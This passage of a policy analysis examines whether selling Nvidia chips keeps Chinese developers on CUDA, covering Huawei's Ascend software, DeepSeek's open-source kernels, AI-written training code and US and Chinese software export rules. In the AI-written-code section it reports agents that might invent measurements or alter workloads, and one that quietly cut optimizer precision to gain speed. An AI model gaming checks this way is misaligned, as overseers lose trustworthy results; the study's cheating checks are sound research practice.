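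The shortage of chips weakens the second premise further. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. While chips are this scarce, a developer that buys an H200 instead of an Ascend mostly leaves the Ascend for another buyer. Nvidia's sales could deprive Huawei of customers only if they were large enough to end the shortage. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved would be a large delivery, but IDC's figures imply that China buys about 2 million accelerators every six months.

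Selling Nvidia chips could still draw the best engineers away from Ascend. A lab with plenty of H200s might leave Ascend to its inference team, so Huawei would learn less about large training runs. This is the most plausible remaining part of the second premise, but Beijing can counter the effect by asking the labs to keep working on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

### Did the controls speed up the Chinese stack?

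Huang and Sacks have a stronger case when they say that bans helped to create Nvidia's rival, and the order of events is consistent with this. Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025. In August, Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code. Tencent declared its infrastructure ready in September, and DeepSeek released a model tuned for Ascend in April 2026. Bruegel points out that none of the main supports for Huawei's software, including the open toolkit and the protected home market, existed in meaningful form two years earlier.

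The order of events makes the effect look larger than it was, though. Huawei was already sending engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. The success of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 also raised demand for inference, so companies would have looked for more chips under any export policy.

Google, Amazon and Meta have all designed their own accelerators, even though nobody has ever stopped American companies from buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia's high margins give any large customer a reason to try, including China's largest internet companies. Bruegel adds that these American firms still largely rely on the PyTorch and CUDA ecosystem for broad adoption. That supports the argument that selling Nvidia chips keeps developers on CUDA, since a buyer with free access to them may build an alternative and still be slow to leave.

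The controls probably led Chinese labs to take Ascend seriously sooner, though nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner. Reopening sales now can't reverse this, because the code for Ascend already exists and much of it is public. The case for selling was much stronger in 2023, before Chinese labs had written that code.

### What sets the cost of leaving CUDA

Bruegel says switching from CUDA means rewriting code, facing uncertain performance and losing optimised libraries. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the size of the buyer.

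Suppose that moving a company's software to Ascend takes 15 engineer-years at $300,000 each, or $4.5 million. Suppose also that a chip costs $20,000 and lasts four years, that the move delays use of the chips by six months, and that the new code then runs 20% slower than it should. These are round numbers to show the proportions.

| Cost | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The chips themselves | $2 million | $200 million |
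| Rewriting the code | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Six months' delay | $0.25 million | $25 million |
| Code that stays 20% slower | $0.4 million | $40 million |

The small company would spend more than twice as much on engineers as on hardware, so it stays with CUDA unless somebody else does the work. The engineers' pay hardly matters to the large lab, which loses more from delay and slow code, and a few dozen good programmers can reduce both. Frontier labs can therefore leave CUDA long before ordinary companies do, even though the labs' code is more complicated.

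Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, said in September 2026 that leading AI labs no longer valued CUDA as much as they had two years earlier, according to Huxiu (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is entirely right about leading labs, thousands of smaller companies could still use CUDA.

### How the cost has fallen

For most developers, PyTorch removes more of the work of leaving CUDA than anything else does. A team that never writes its own kernels can load Huawei's adapter and keep its code, so it only has to deal with bugs and missing operations. Bruegel notes that Huawei sits on PyTorch's governing body along with Nvidia, Meta, Google and others. Huawei can therefore at least argue for changes that suit chips other than Nvidia's.

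Opening CANN's source code lets outside engineers find and repair faults themselves when a kernel crashes, instead of waiting for Huawei. Huawei has also been recruiting Chinese labs and universities to contribute. But access to the code only helps people who understand it, and Chinese developers continue to report serious usability problems with CANN.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR makes it easier to move code that developers wrote directly in CUDA. To add two lists of a million numbers in CUDA, a programmer writes the instructions for one pair of numbers and launches a million threads, which the chip runs in groups of 32 called warps. Older Ascends required a very different program. The programmer had to copy a piece of each list into the core's local memory, add the pieces with the vector unit, and copy the result back, while arranging for the copying and adding to overlap.

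Zuhair reports in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers* that CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software, adds close equivalents of CUDA's threads, warps and way of launching kernels. Developers can keep the structure of a CUDA program, but they must recompile it and adjust the number and grouping of threads for the new chip. The article also quotes a Reuters report in which people familiar with the plans say that technology companies are much happier with the chip because it is more compatible with CUDA.

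Calling the 950PR "CUDA-compatible" is still an overstatement. The fastest CUDA kernels for matrix multiplication and attention use instructions that exist only on particular generations of Nvidia chips, and a shared thread model does not replace those instructions. The only evidence so far is praise from anonymous customers. A useful test would measure how many of a hundred real CUDA kernels run correctly on the 950PR after a day's work, and how fast they run.

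### DeepSeek's six modules for Ascend

DeepSeek attacked the problem of the fast kernels directly. On 30 September 2026 it released six open-source modules for Ascend, which 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, describes:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Lets developers write kernels in a high-level language and compiles them for Ascend |
| DeepGEMM | Speeds up matrix multiplication |
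| DeepEP | Moves data between large numbers of chips |
| TileKernels | Handles routine vector calculations and memory access |
| FlashMLA | Computes sparse attention, which makes long texts cheaper |
| DeepSelect | Picks out the data that a later step needs |

Each module matches one that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia chips, so a developer who built on the Nvidia versions should find a counterpart for each. DeepSeek also says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

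TileLang matters most for the argument about sales. In TileLang, a programmer describes how to move and multiply blocks of a matrix, and the compiler works out the instructions for the particular chip. DeepSeek first proved the method on Nvidia's platform, where it now writes most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang instead of CUDA. Those kernels still rely on CUDA's driver and compiler, so selling Nvidia chips to DeepSeek keeps it using that software, but cannot make it write its code in CUDA. Lutnick's plan depends on developers who use Nvidia chips making a habit of programming in CUDA, and China's best-known lab has begun to move away from that habit.

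The announcement may overstate how useful the modules are. DeepSeek says that performance came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests, which leaves out the tests that went less well. It also had what it calls unreserved support from Huawei's team, and the two companies worked together on a 128-chip system based on the Ascend 950 (龙, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*). A company with older Ascend chips and without that support may get much less out of the modules. The modules also build on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*), so faults in Huawei's lower software layers remain.

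### What AI-written code adds

For smaller companies, much of the cost of switching is programmers' time, and AI can now do some of the programming. The best evidence on training software for both vendors' chips comes from He and colleagues, whose AI agents wrote a separate training program for each combination of model and chip.

*ForgeTrain* argues that general frameworks contain code that a particular model and chip don't need. In the main directory of Megatron-LM, the standard framework on Nvidia chips, about one line in 134 is a branch that checks a setting. A program written for one model on one type of chip can leave out these checks. Such programs used to be too expensive to write, but AI agents have made them cheap.

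The agent works in two stages, starting from an empty repository with an existing framework as its reference. First it must reproduce the reference's calculations bit for bit at every point the system checks. Then it may reorder and combine operations to gain speed, as long as the model still learns equally well. The system tests each change in a real training run and keeps it only if it passes. The agent cannot edit the tests, and a second agent looks for cheating, such as invented measurements or an altered workload.

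Every one of the seven programs beat its reference:

| Model | Chips | MFU of the standard software | MFU of the AI-written program | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 2 H100s | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM4, 0.5 billion | 2 H100s | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM5, 1 billion | 2 H100s | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM4, 8 billion | 8 H100s | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
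| MiniCPM5, 16 billion, mixture of experts | 8 H100s | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| MiniCPM5, 1 billion | 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5, 130 million | 2 Ascend 910s | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

Agents gained most on Ascend and on the mixture-of-experts model, where the standard software was weakest. In a separate run on 16 H100s, an agent took about ten hours to overtake Megatron-LM and another two to three days to reach its final speed.

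Models trained with the AI-written program were about as good as those trained with the standard software, though scores on individual tests varied more than the averages. On Ascend, the one-billion-weight model averaged 38.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 38.9 for the model trained with Huawei's framework. It scored 3.5 points higher on one programming test and 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test. The 130-million-weight model averaged 23.9 with the AI-written program and 23.0 with the standard software.

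Two further experiments show why the strict procedure matters. In one, an agent working without it on the mixture-of-experts model sped up training by lowering the precision of the optimizer's numbers, which could have damaged the model without anyone noticing. In the other, the agent kept its list of milestones but had no rule for acceptable training quality. It insisted on exact agreement, avoided changes that would have helped, and stalled at about 37% MFU, compared with 46.1% under the full procedure.

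The agents' starting point matters most for judging how hard it is to leave CUDA. On Ascend, they had a working reference in Huawei's MindSpeed or PyTorch with Huawei's adapter, and CANN underneath. The experiment therefore shows that AI can improve an existing port, but it is weaker evidence that AI can make the first port to a chip whose software barely works. The agents wrote their own matrix and attention kernels only on the H100, where one kernel beat the best human-written one for the backward pass of attention by 5.6%. He and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate the method on larger models or test how well such programs hold up under long-term maintenance.

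Other 2026 tests fill part of the gap on Ascend kernels. In *AscendCraft*, AI produced far more correct kernels when it wrote in a simpler language first than when it wrote Ascend code directly. The lesson, which matches DeepSeek's experience with TileLang, is that a good intermediate language helps both people and AI. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* trains a model to write Ascend kernels in Triton and warns about loose test tolerances. That warning applies to any company that uses AI to port its code, because a wrong kernel that passes the test can cost more than the programmers the AI replaced.

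As AI makes code less expensive to write, customers become less locked in to any chipmaker's software. If an agent can move a company's software from CUDA to CANN in a week, another can move it back. Nvidia would then find it easier to win back Chinese customers if both governments allowed it, and Huawei would find it harder to keep them. This weakens the argument that every month of lost sales does permanent damage to Nvidia's position in China.

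### Using the dependence

Even if sales did keep Chinese labs on CUDA, the US government would still have to gain something from that dependence, and the record is discouraging. The clearest recent attempt to cut off a chip that China relied on was the H20 restriction of April 2025. Nvidia lost money, the Chinese government sped up its move to domestic chips, and the H20s already in China kept working.

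China's dependence on American chips would be most useful to Washington if it threatened to cut off supply but never did so. The threat has to be credible, though, and every sign that Washington might carry it out gives Beijing another reason to prepare. Xu concedes that Huawei's chips are weaker than imported ones but argues that customers can count on getting them (ServerNews). Lutnick's remark about addiction helped that argument somewhat. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found the remark insulting and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

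### More computing power now against a possible delay later

Opponents of sales reply that the chips add computing power immediately, while the benefit depends on a guess about how developers will behave several years from now. A rough calculation shows how long the sales would have to delay Chinese software to be worthwhile.

If China's peak compute at the end of 2026 is counted as 100 units, Chinese-made chips provide 45 of them. The 879,000 approved chips would add about 23 units, or roughly 90 unit-years over a four-year working life. If Chinese software now gets two thirds as much out of a chip as Nvidia's does, closing that gap would add 15 units. Sales would therefore have to delay Chinese software from catching up by six years to deprive China of as much computing as they supplied.

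The answer changes if China makes many more chips. With four times as many Chinese-made chips in use, mature software would add 60 units, and a delay of a year and a half would be enough. At Huawei's 2026 rate of output, China would need about six years to reach that number, and by then most of the H200s would be worn out or obsolete. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that sales could reduce Huawei's income and slow its hardware development. This effect is probably small for now, because Huawei is limited more by shortages of memory and factory capacity than by a lack of customers.

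Measured in computing power, selling the approved chips seems to do Washington more harm than good unless Chinese chip production grows much faster than expected. The sales also bring Nvidia revenue that pays for research on its next chips, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether developers stay on CUDA.

### Huawei's sales abroad

Sacks's worry about foreign markets is reasonable in the long run but premature. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that Ascend should be able to run every AI model in China and beyond.

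Xu was more modest about selling the 950 abroad. He told reporters that Huawei falls far short of meeting demand at home and has no plan for a full expansion overseas, though it has supplied very small quantities to a few countries that badly wanted the chips (Wallstreetcn). He expects global supply and demand for AI chips to balance around 2029, and later in China (Huxiu). Until then, each Ascend that Huawei exports leaves one fewer for customers waiting in China. Huawei will still likely supply a few showpiece data centres abroad, because Beijing may value them for more than their revenue. DeepSeek's modules could spread abroad faster than the chips, but they are of little use to a foreign developer who can't buy an Ascend.

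### What would show that lock-in is holding or gone

| What to watch | If CUDA still holds developers | If it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| A lab receives many H200s | It lets its Ascend code go out of date | It keeps both versions working |
| New kernels from leading labs | They appear for Nvidia first and for Ascend months later | They appear for both within days |
| Flagship pre-training | Labs avoid Ascend even when they have enough of the chips | Several labs choose Ascend without Huawei's engineers on site |
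| Ordinary companies | They need Huawei's staff to move their software | They manage with public documentation and AI agents |
| Washington cuts off a supply | Projects stop because code has to be rewritten | Projects slow down only for lack of chips |

The evidence as of late 2026 is mixed. DeepSeek's kernels are close to the right-hand column, but flagship training is still mostly in the left. That could change from 2027, when Xu expects many models to be trained on large systems of Ascend 950DTs, which Huawei is due to start shipping in volume around the turn of the year. If the systems arrive and the leading labs still use them only for inference, something other than supply is keeping the labs from training on them.

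A lab may prefer Nvidia's chips because they are faster, rather than because they run CUDA. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare rental prices for Nvidia's H20 and the Ascend 950DT. The H20 has about the same memory bandwidth as the 950DT and less than a third of its peak arithmetic, so its specifications give no reason to pay more for it. Chinese companies own a great many H20s and can rent them to one another. If an hour on an H20 costs more than an hour on a 950DT, the difference is roughly what Chinese developers will still pay to stay on CUDA.

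## Whether export law could reach AI chip software

If selling chips can't reliably keep Chinese developers on CUDA, the US government could restrict the software instead. Export law already covers some software, but how far it could reach into the code that runs AI chips depends on why governments can control chips.

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons:

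- Large-scale AI is detectable, because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Chips are excludable. They are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a buyer.
- Computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps such as chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

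They add that it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms and trained models. Chip software is more like these than like chips.

The biggest difference between chip and software controls is that a single leak can defeat a software control. If smugglers get one chip in ten past a chip control, it still denies the buyer 90% of the computing power, and chip controls have survived the smuggling of perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents. But one person can carry a software library into China on a memory stick, and every data centre in the country can be running it within days.

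### How five kinds of software do on the four properties

| Software | Detectable? | Excludable? | Countable? | Few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's closed libraries | Rarely, unless the software contacts Nvidia | New versions yes, old copies no | Only through the chips they run on | Yes, one |
| PyTorch, Triton, vLLM | No | No | No | A few lead, but anyone can take over the code |
| CANN | No | Only by Huawei, for unpublished parts | No | Yes, one, in China |
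| Engineers' knowledge | No | Partly, through rules on employment | Roughly, by headcount | No |
| Code written by AI | No | Only by denying access to the AI model | No | A few leading labs, several of them Chinese |

Of all AI chip software, Nvidia's libraries come closest to being controllable under export law. Nvidia keeps the source code secret, so nobody else has its new kernels until it releases them. But a lab with H100s and a 2026 copy of cuBLAS can keep multiplying matrices for as long as the chips last. A cut-off would hurt when the lab bought a new generation of chips, which need new drivers, or wanted a fast kernel for a new kind of model. DeepSeek already writes most of its own kernels, so losing access to new Nvidia kernels would matter less to it than to an ordinary company.

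Open AI software is harder to cut off than chips, although its supply can look almost as concentrated. PyTorch began at Meta, vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI developed Triton from a doctoral project at Harvard. But a country that loses access to PyTorch's developers still has all of the software and can carry on from the last version it downloaded. If it lost access to advanced lithography machines, it would need many years to build its own.

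The knowledge needed to write fast kernels for Ascend is scarcer than the code itself. It takes years to learn, which is why Huawei had to send its own teams to customers. A government can forbid its citizens to do this work for a foreign company, but most of the people who know Ascend well already work in China.

AI-written code weakens even that control, because AI agents can do the work of some of the scarce engineers. Denying China the best American models would not prevent this, since He and colleagues found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 can also write such code.

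### Listed software and published software

An item must first be "subject to the EAR". Officials then look at whether it is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The rules apply to American items anywhere in the world. Under Part 734, they also cover some foreign-made products that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software.

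The control list covers software and technology as well as hardware. For AI chips, the software and technology entries mainly cover software and know-how for developing or producing the chips and the computers built around them. They usually do not cover a library that runs on a finished chip, so Nvidia can supply one without a licence to most Chinese companies, though not to those the US government has singled out. The November 2026 rule did not change this focus. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries includes software and technology related to the chips, but the rule mainly targets data centres that provide computing power.

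The Commerce Department could write a new export control entry for kernels, compilers and communication libraries designed for advanced AI chips. The entry would cover Nvidia's and AMD's unpublished software but not most of the code Chinese chips depend on, because the regulations exclude anything already published.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and charging for it is allowed as long as anyone can buy it. PyTorch, Triton and vLLM clearly qualify because their licences let everyone copy and pass on the code. Anyone can download CUDA free of charge, but Nvidia's licence limits redistribution, so CUDA probably remains subject to the EAR.

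The section has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets separate criteria. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. The US government could add a third exception for software written for Chinese AI chips, and Americans would then need a licence to post it.

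The gun exception shows how narrow such a rule has to be. It covers files that a machine can use directly to make one recognisable object. An AI kernel written in Triton, however, can be compiled for Nvidia, AMD or Ascend chips. A rule limited to code that mentions Ascend would miss kernels written for general use, while a rule that covered those kernels would make American developers seek permission to publish their ordinary work. Neither rule would remove the copies already in China. American courts have also treated source code as speech in some cases, so a ban on publishing it would probably be challenged in court.

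*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reaches a similar view about AI models that anyone can download. Developers lose control of these models once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other chokepoints. The remote-access rule follows this approach by regulating a data centre full of chips, which officials can find and count. It does not regulate the programs that Chinese customers run there. BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote use of American computing into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

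### The Entity List and American engineers

The Entity List names companies that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR, including items that most other Chinese companies can get without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019. An American company needs a licence to send Huawei an unpublished compiler, and probably won't get one. But Huawei can still download PyTorch, because PyTorch is not subject to the EAR and the list therefore doesn't restrict it. Closed software can also reach Huawei through customers that are not on the list.

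Washington can restrict work that never appears as a file by limiting what American citizens, residents and companies do. The existing limits are strict about chip factories. When they took effect in October 2022, American equipment suppliers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days. Engineers who have to work on site are easy to identify, and their employers usually will not risk prosecution.

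The limits on AI work are much narrower. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes guidance on Americans who support the training of AI models for companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The restriction depends on whether they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who speeds up an attention kernel in public will not normally know of any such use.

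The Commerce Department could write a broader rule against helping anyone develop software for Chinese AI chips. The rule would stop Americans from working or consulting for Huawei, which might deprive the company of a few very good people, but it could not stop the Chinese engineers who do most of the work.

### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, released on 13 May 2025, is the closest Washington has come to regulating how people use Chinese chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item subject to the EAR if they know that it was, or will be, involved in a violation. The prohibited dealings include selling, buying, financing, storing and using the item, and the list ends with "or otherwise service".

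The guidance applies this to Chinese chips by reasoning backwards through their manufacture:

1. A Chinese AI chip was probably designed with American software, or made with equipment that depends on American technology.
2. The designer therefore probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could also require one.
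3. Without those licences, making the chip broke the rules.
4. Anyone who knows this and then uses the chip breaks them too.

The BIS guidance also helps to prove the last step, knowledge, because a company that has read the warning can hardly claim it didn't know. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, sees the guidance as an attempt to deter companies in the United States and abroad.

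News of the guidance made it sound more absolute than it is. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported Commerce as saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates the controls, and Snyder (2025), in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, summarised it the same way. The guidance says that using them "risks violating" the controls. It sets up a presumption that a buyer could rebut by showing that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the design files and the delivery of the chips. The chance to rebut is unlikely to help buyers of Huawei's chips, but it matters for the legal argument because the violation lies in how the chip was made. If Huawei ever made an Ascend without American design software or equipment that depends on American technology, the presumption would lose most of its basis.

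The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It doesn't name the newer 950, but the same reasoning covers that chip. Its total processing performance is about 7,900, half that of an H200 but above the 4,800 at which the main export control entry for advanced chips starts.

The penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, and how well they deter a company depends on what it still needs from the United States. A Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips has a lot to lose by adding a few Ascends, whereas Huawei has already lost most of what Washington could withhold. The guidance is therefore much more effective at keeping Ascend chips out of foreign markets than at changing what happens in China. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI diffusion rule* advises companies outside the United States to check whether they have such chips in stock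 or in their products, and notes that they may have to report themselves or ask for authorisation.

The BIS restrictions on Ascend chips apply to software work only when it involves using or servicing a chip. An engineer who tests a kernel on a 910C is using the chip, and one who installs a driver for a customer is arguably servicing it. It would be much harder to argue that someone who has never touched an Ascend "services" one by posting code that a stranger later runs. BIS says it won't pursue people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its capabilities, as in destructive testing. That probably protects a laboratory that measures a single chip, but it would not obviously protect someone running a server that tests every new version of an open-source project for bugs.

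### Model weights: a control that never took effect

A trained model's weights are also a kind of software, and in January 2025 the United States tried to add them to its export control list through the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as were used to train Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Although the government wanted to control AI software worldwide, the entry excluded models whose weights anyone could download.

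The entry was never tested. According to Snyder, BIS announced the planned repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* adds that enforcement officials were told not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

A year later the Commerce Department imposed export controls directly on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the cybersecurity model Mythos 5. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that it did so after officials became dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. By 1 July the department had decided to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected both models to be reactivated for their users. So Washington can interrupt access to unpublished software within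 weeks, at least when one American company holds it.

Nvidia's libraries are harder to control than Anthropic's models. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and sends customers only the answers, so it can switch off access. Nvidia's libraries have to run on the customer's own machines, so each release gives the customer a complete working copy. An order to stop distributing them can affect only future releases.

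### Control by coupling

Nvidia can avoid part of this problem because it makes both the software and the chip. If the software works only on Nvidia's chips, and the chips work only with software that Nvidia approves, a control on either one also controls the other. Nvidia has three ways to tie them together.

Licence terms are the weakest way to restrict AI chip software. Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids users from decompiling the output of its tools to translate it for another company's chips. The licence for its gaming-card drivers has ruled out most data-centre use since 2017, although the cards are capable of it. Such terms matter to a company that Nvidia can sue, but a Chinese court might not enforce them on Washington's behalf, and they don't bind Huawei if it writes its own software from scratch.

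Signed firmware is stronger, because the chip enforces it. Firmware is the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts. Nvidia signs this code with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before running the code. Changing the code invalidates the signature, and nobody without the key can make a new one. For this reason, volunteers who wrote an open-source driver for Nvidia's cards could not run many of them at full speed for years. In principle, Nvidia could sell a chip that slows down unless it receives a newly signed permit every three months.

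Limits that a chipmaker sets through software can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia used its driver and firmware to halve the speed at which its RTX 3060 card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver without the limit.

Withholding updates would require no new technology, since Nvidia would only have to stop supplying new drivers and libraries to customers in China. Chips already there would keep working with their current software, but that software would gradually become outdated and its faults would go unfixed. The harm would be small at first and would grow as AI models changed.

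The estimate for the end of 2026 shows how much of China's computing power such measures could affect:

| Chips | Share of China's peak compute | What coupling could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 26% | Little need for it, since the data centre can close the customer's account |
| Smuggled | 17% | Withhold updates, if Nvidia can tell who is downloading them |
| Bought legally | 12% | Withhold updates |
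| Chinese-made | 45% | Nothing |

A permit system would have to be built into the chip before the sale, because an owner can refuse any later update that adds one. Few new chips are now going to China. Chen (2026) notes in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Beijing is also alert to the possibility of such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied having. If Washington could switch off a chip remotely, Chinese buyers would have a strong reason to choose Huawei instead.

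Huawei writes the firmware for its Ascend chips, holds the keys and decides who gets updates. Coupling therefore gives Washington no way to affect them, though they are the chips that benefit most from better Chinese software.

### A worked case: stopping American help for an Ascend backend

A backend is the part of an open-source project that lets it run on a particular chip. Suppose that Washington decides to stop Americans from contributing to vLLM-Ascend, the serving plugin for Huawei's chips. Under the current rules, the answer depends on what each contributor does:

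| What an American does | Likely position under the current rules |
|---|---|
| Posts a kernel for Ascend in the public repository without using a chip | Published software, outside the EAR |
| Tests the kernel on a 910C | "Use" of the chip, so General Prohibition 10 probably applies |
| Pays for an Ascend server to test the project's code | Buying or financing the chip, with the same result |
| Sends Huawei a fix that neither side publishes | Export to a company on the Entity List, which needs a licence |
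| Improves vLLM's memory management for all chips | Published software, though Ascend's users benefit |

Careful American companies would already avoid the three middle activities, which is a real handicap because few people can write good kernels for a chip they aren't allowed to run. Washington would still need a new rule to cover the first activity, either a third exception to the section on published software or a ban on Americans' support for Chinese chip software. The last activity also helps Huawei, and no government could stop it without stopping work on vLLM.

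If Commerce issued the rule anyway, large American companies would comply the same week, because their lawyers would insist on it. Some would also leave any project that involves Huawei, possibly including PyTorch's governing body, where Huawei has a seat. Individuals would be harder to police, because many contributors use pseudonyms and a name doesn't reveal a person's nationality. An investigator would also have to decide whether a change that helps five kinds of chip counts as help for one of them. The rule would mainly deter people with something to lose, most of whom don't write code for Ascend.

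vLLM's design limits the damage further. According to Chi and Xu, a Huawei specialist said that Huawei had contributed the project's plug-in mechanism. The mechanism lets developers keep the code for Ascend in a separate repository rather than in the main project. The US government could press the maintainers to remove it, but Intel and IBM also use it for their chips.

Huawei's obvious response would be a domestic fork, a separate copy of the project that its own developers maintain. The fork would start with all the public code, and its maintainers could keep copying later improvements to vLLM and PyTorch, since those would still be public. But they would lose influence over the original projects. If PyTorch's developers rename an internal function that Huawei's adapter calls, a Huawei engineer can today ask them for a compatible solution. If they were no longer allowed to reply, the engineer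 would have to repair the Chinese copy and check it again after every new version.

Replacing the American contributors and maintaining a fork would cost little by Huawei's standards. Suppose ten Americans outside Huawei now work full-time on the backend, which is probably a high estimate, and the fork needs another 50 engineers to keep up with changes in the original projects. At $300,000 each, 60 engineers would cost $18 million a year, or about 0.15% of the $12 billion in revenue Huawei reportedly expects from AI chips this year.

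China also has enough engineers to maintain a fork. Chen reports that more than ten Chinese chip makers had adapted SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B to their chips on the day it was released, 17 November 2026. Supporting a small model at launch is an easy test, but it shows that China has many teams that can maintain a backend. Yu, who is not part of Huawei, wrote twelve patches for vLLM-Ascend, and a fork needs people who do that kind of repair every week.

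The ban would probably create a few months of extra work for Huawei in China, but its effect could be larger abroad. Data centre operators in Egypt or Malaysia would have to choose between the widely known version of vLLM and a Chinese copy documented and supported mainly in Chinese. They would also worry about American penalties if they chose the copy.

The US government would also lose a source of information. Much of what outsiders know about Huawei's software comes from public code and bug reports. If the fork moved to a private server, analysts would have to rely much more on Huawei's press releases.

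### China's draft list

China is now considering software controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists 14 of the additions as prohibited and 26 as restricted, which means they can be exported with a licence.

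荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces the interest in foreign control to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing forbade the sale in April 2026. A list of restricted technologies gives officials grounds to step in earlier next time.

Some of the draft's entries cover the software that matters most for large training runs. For clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators, they include high-speed links, fault tolerance in distributed training, communication scheduling and the combination of different types of chip. A Chinese company would need a licence to give a foreign buyer the source code of its cluster-management system, or to export the complete hardware and software plan for a data centre of that size. The draft also restricts technology for designing processors at 14 nanometres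 or below. It does not cover finished chips, so Huawei could still sell its Ascend chips abroad.

Like the American rules, the draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. For large models, 荣 gives three tests, any one of which is enough: training that took at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten best models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro meets the third test but would be exempt because anyone can download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and has more than 2 trillion weights.

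The controls don't cover CANN code that Huawei has already published, but they could cover new releases. The ministry's spokesperson said that publishing a listed AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, with approval practically at once. The same applies when Chinese companies use listed technologies in computing centres that they build and run abroad. Huawei might therefore have to apply for a licence before releasing a new version of HCCL, its communication library, if it contained scheduling methods for very large clusters. The delay would barely affect Huawei, but Beijing would see each release in advance and could later make approval less automatic.

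AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, so ordinary use of Chinese AI remains outside it. Here too the government has focused on copies that leave its territory and let foreigners use software that stays on Chinese servers.

Of all the entries, the cluster entries would affect foreign buyers of Ascend most. Suppose a company in the Gulf buys 50,000 of the chips to train a model of LongCat's size. It can download CANN, but if Beijing withholds the best recovery software, its cluster might be productive 60% of the time instead of 75%, and the run would take 37 days instead of 29.

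## What happened when governments controlled software

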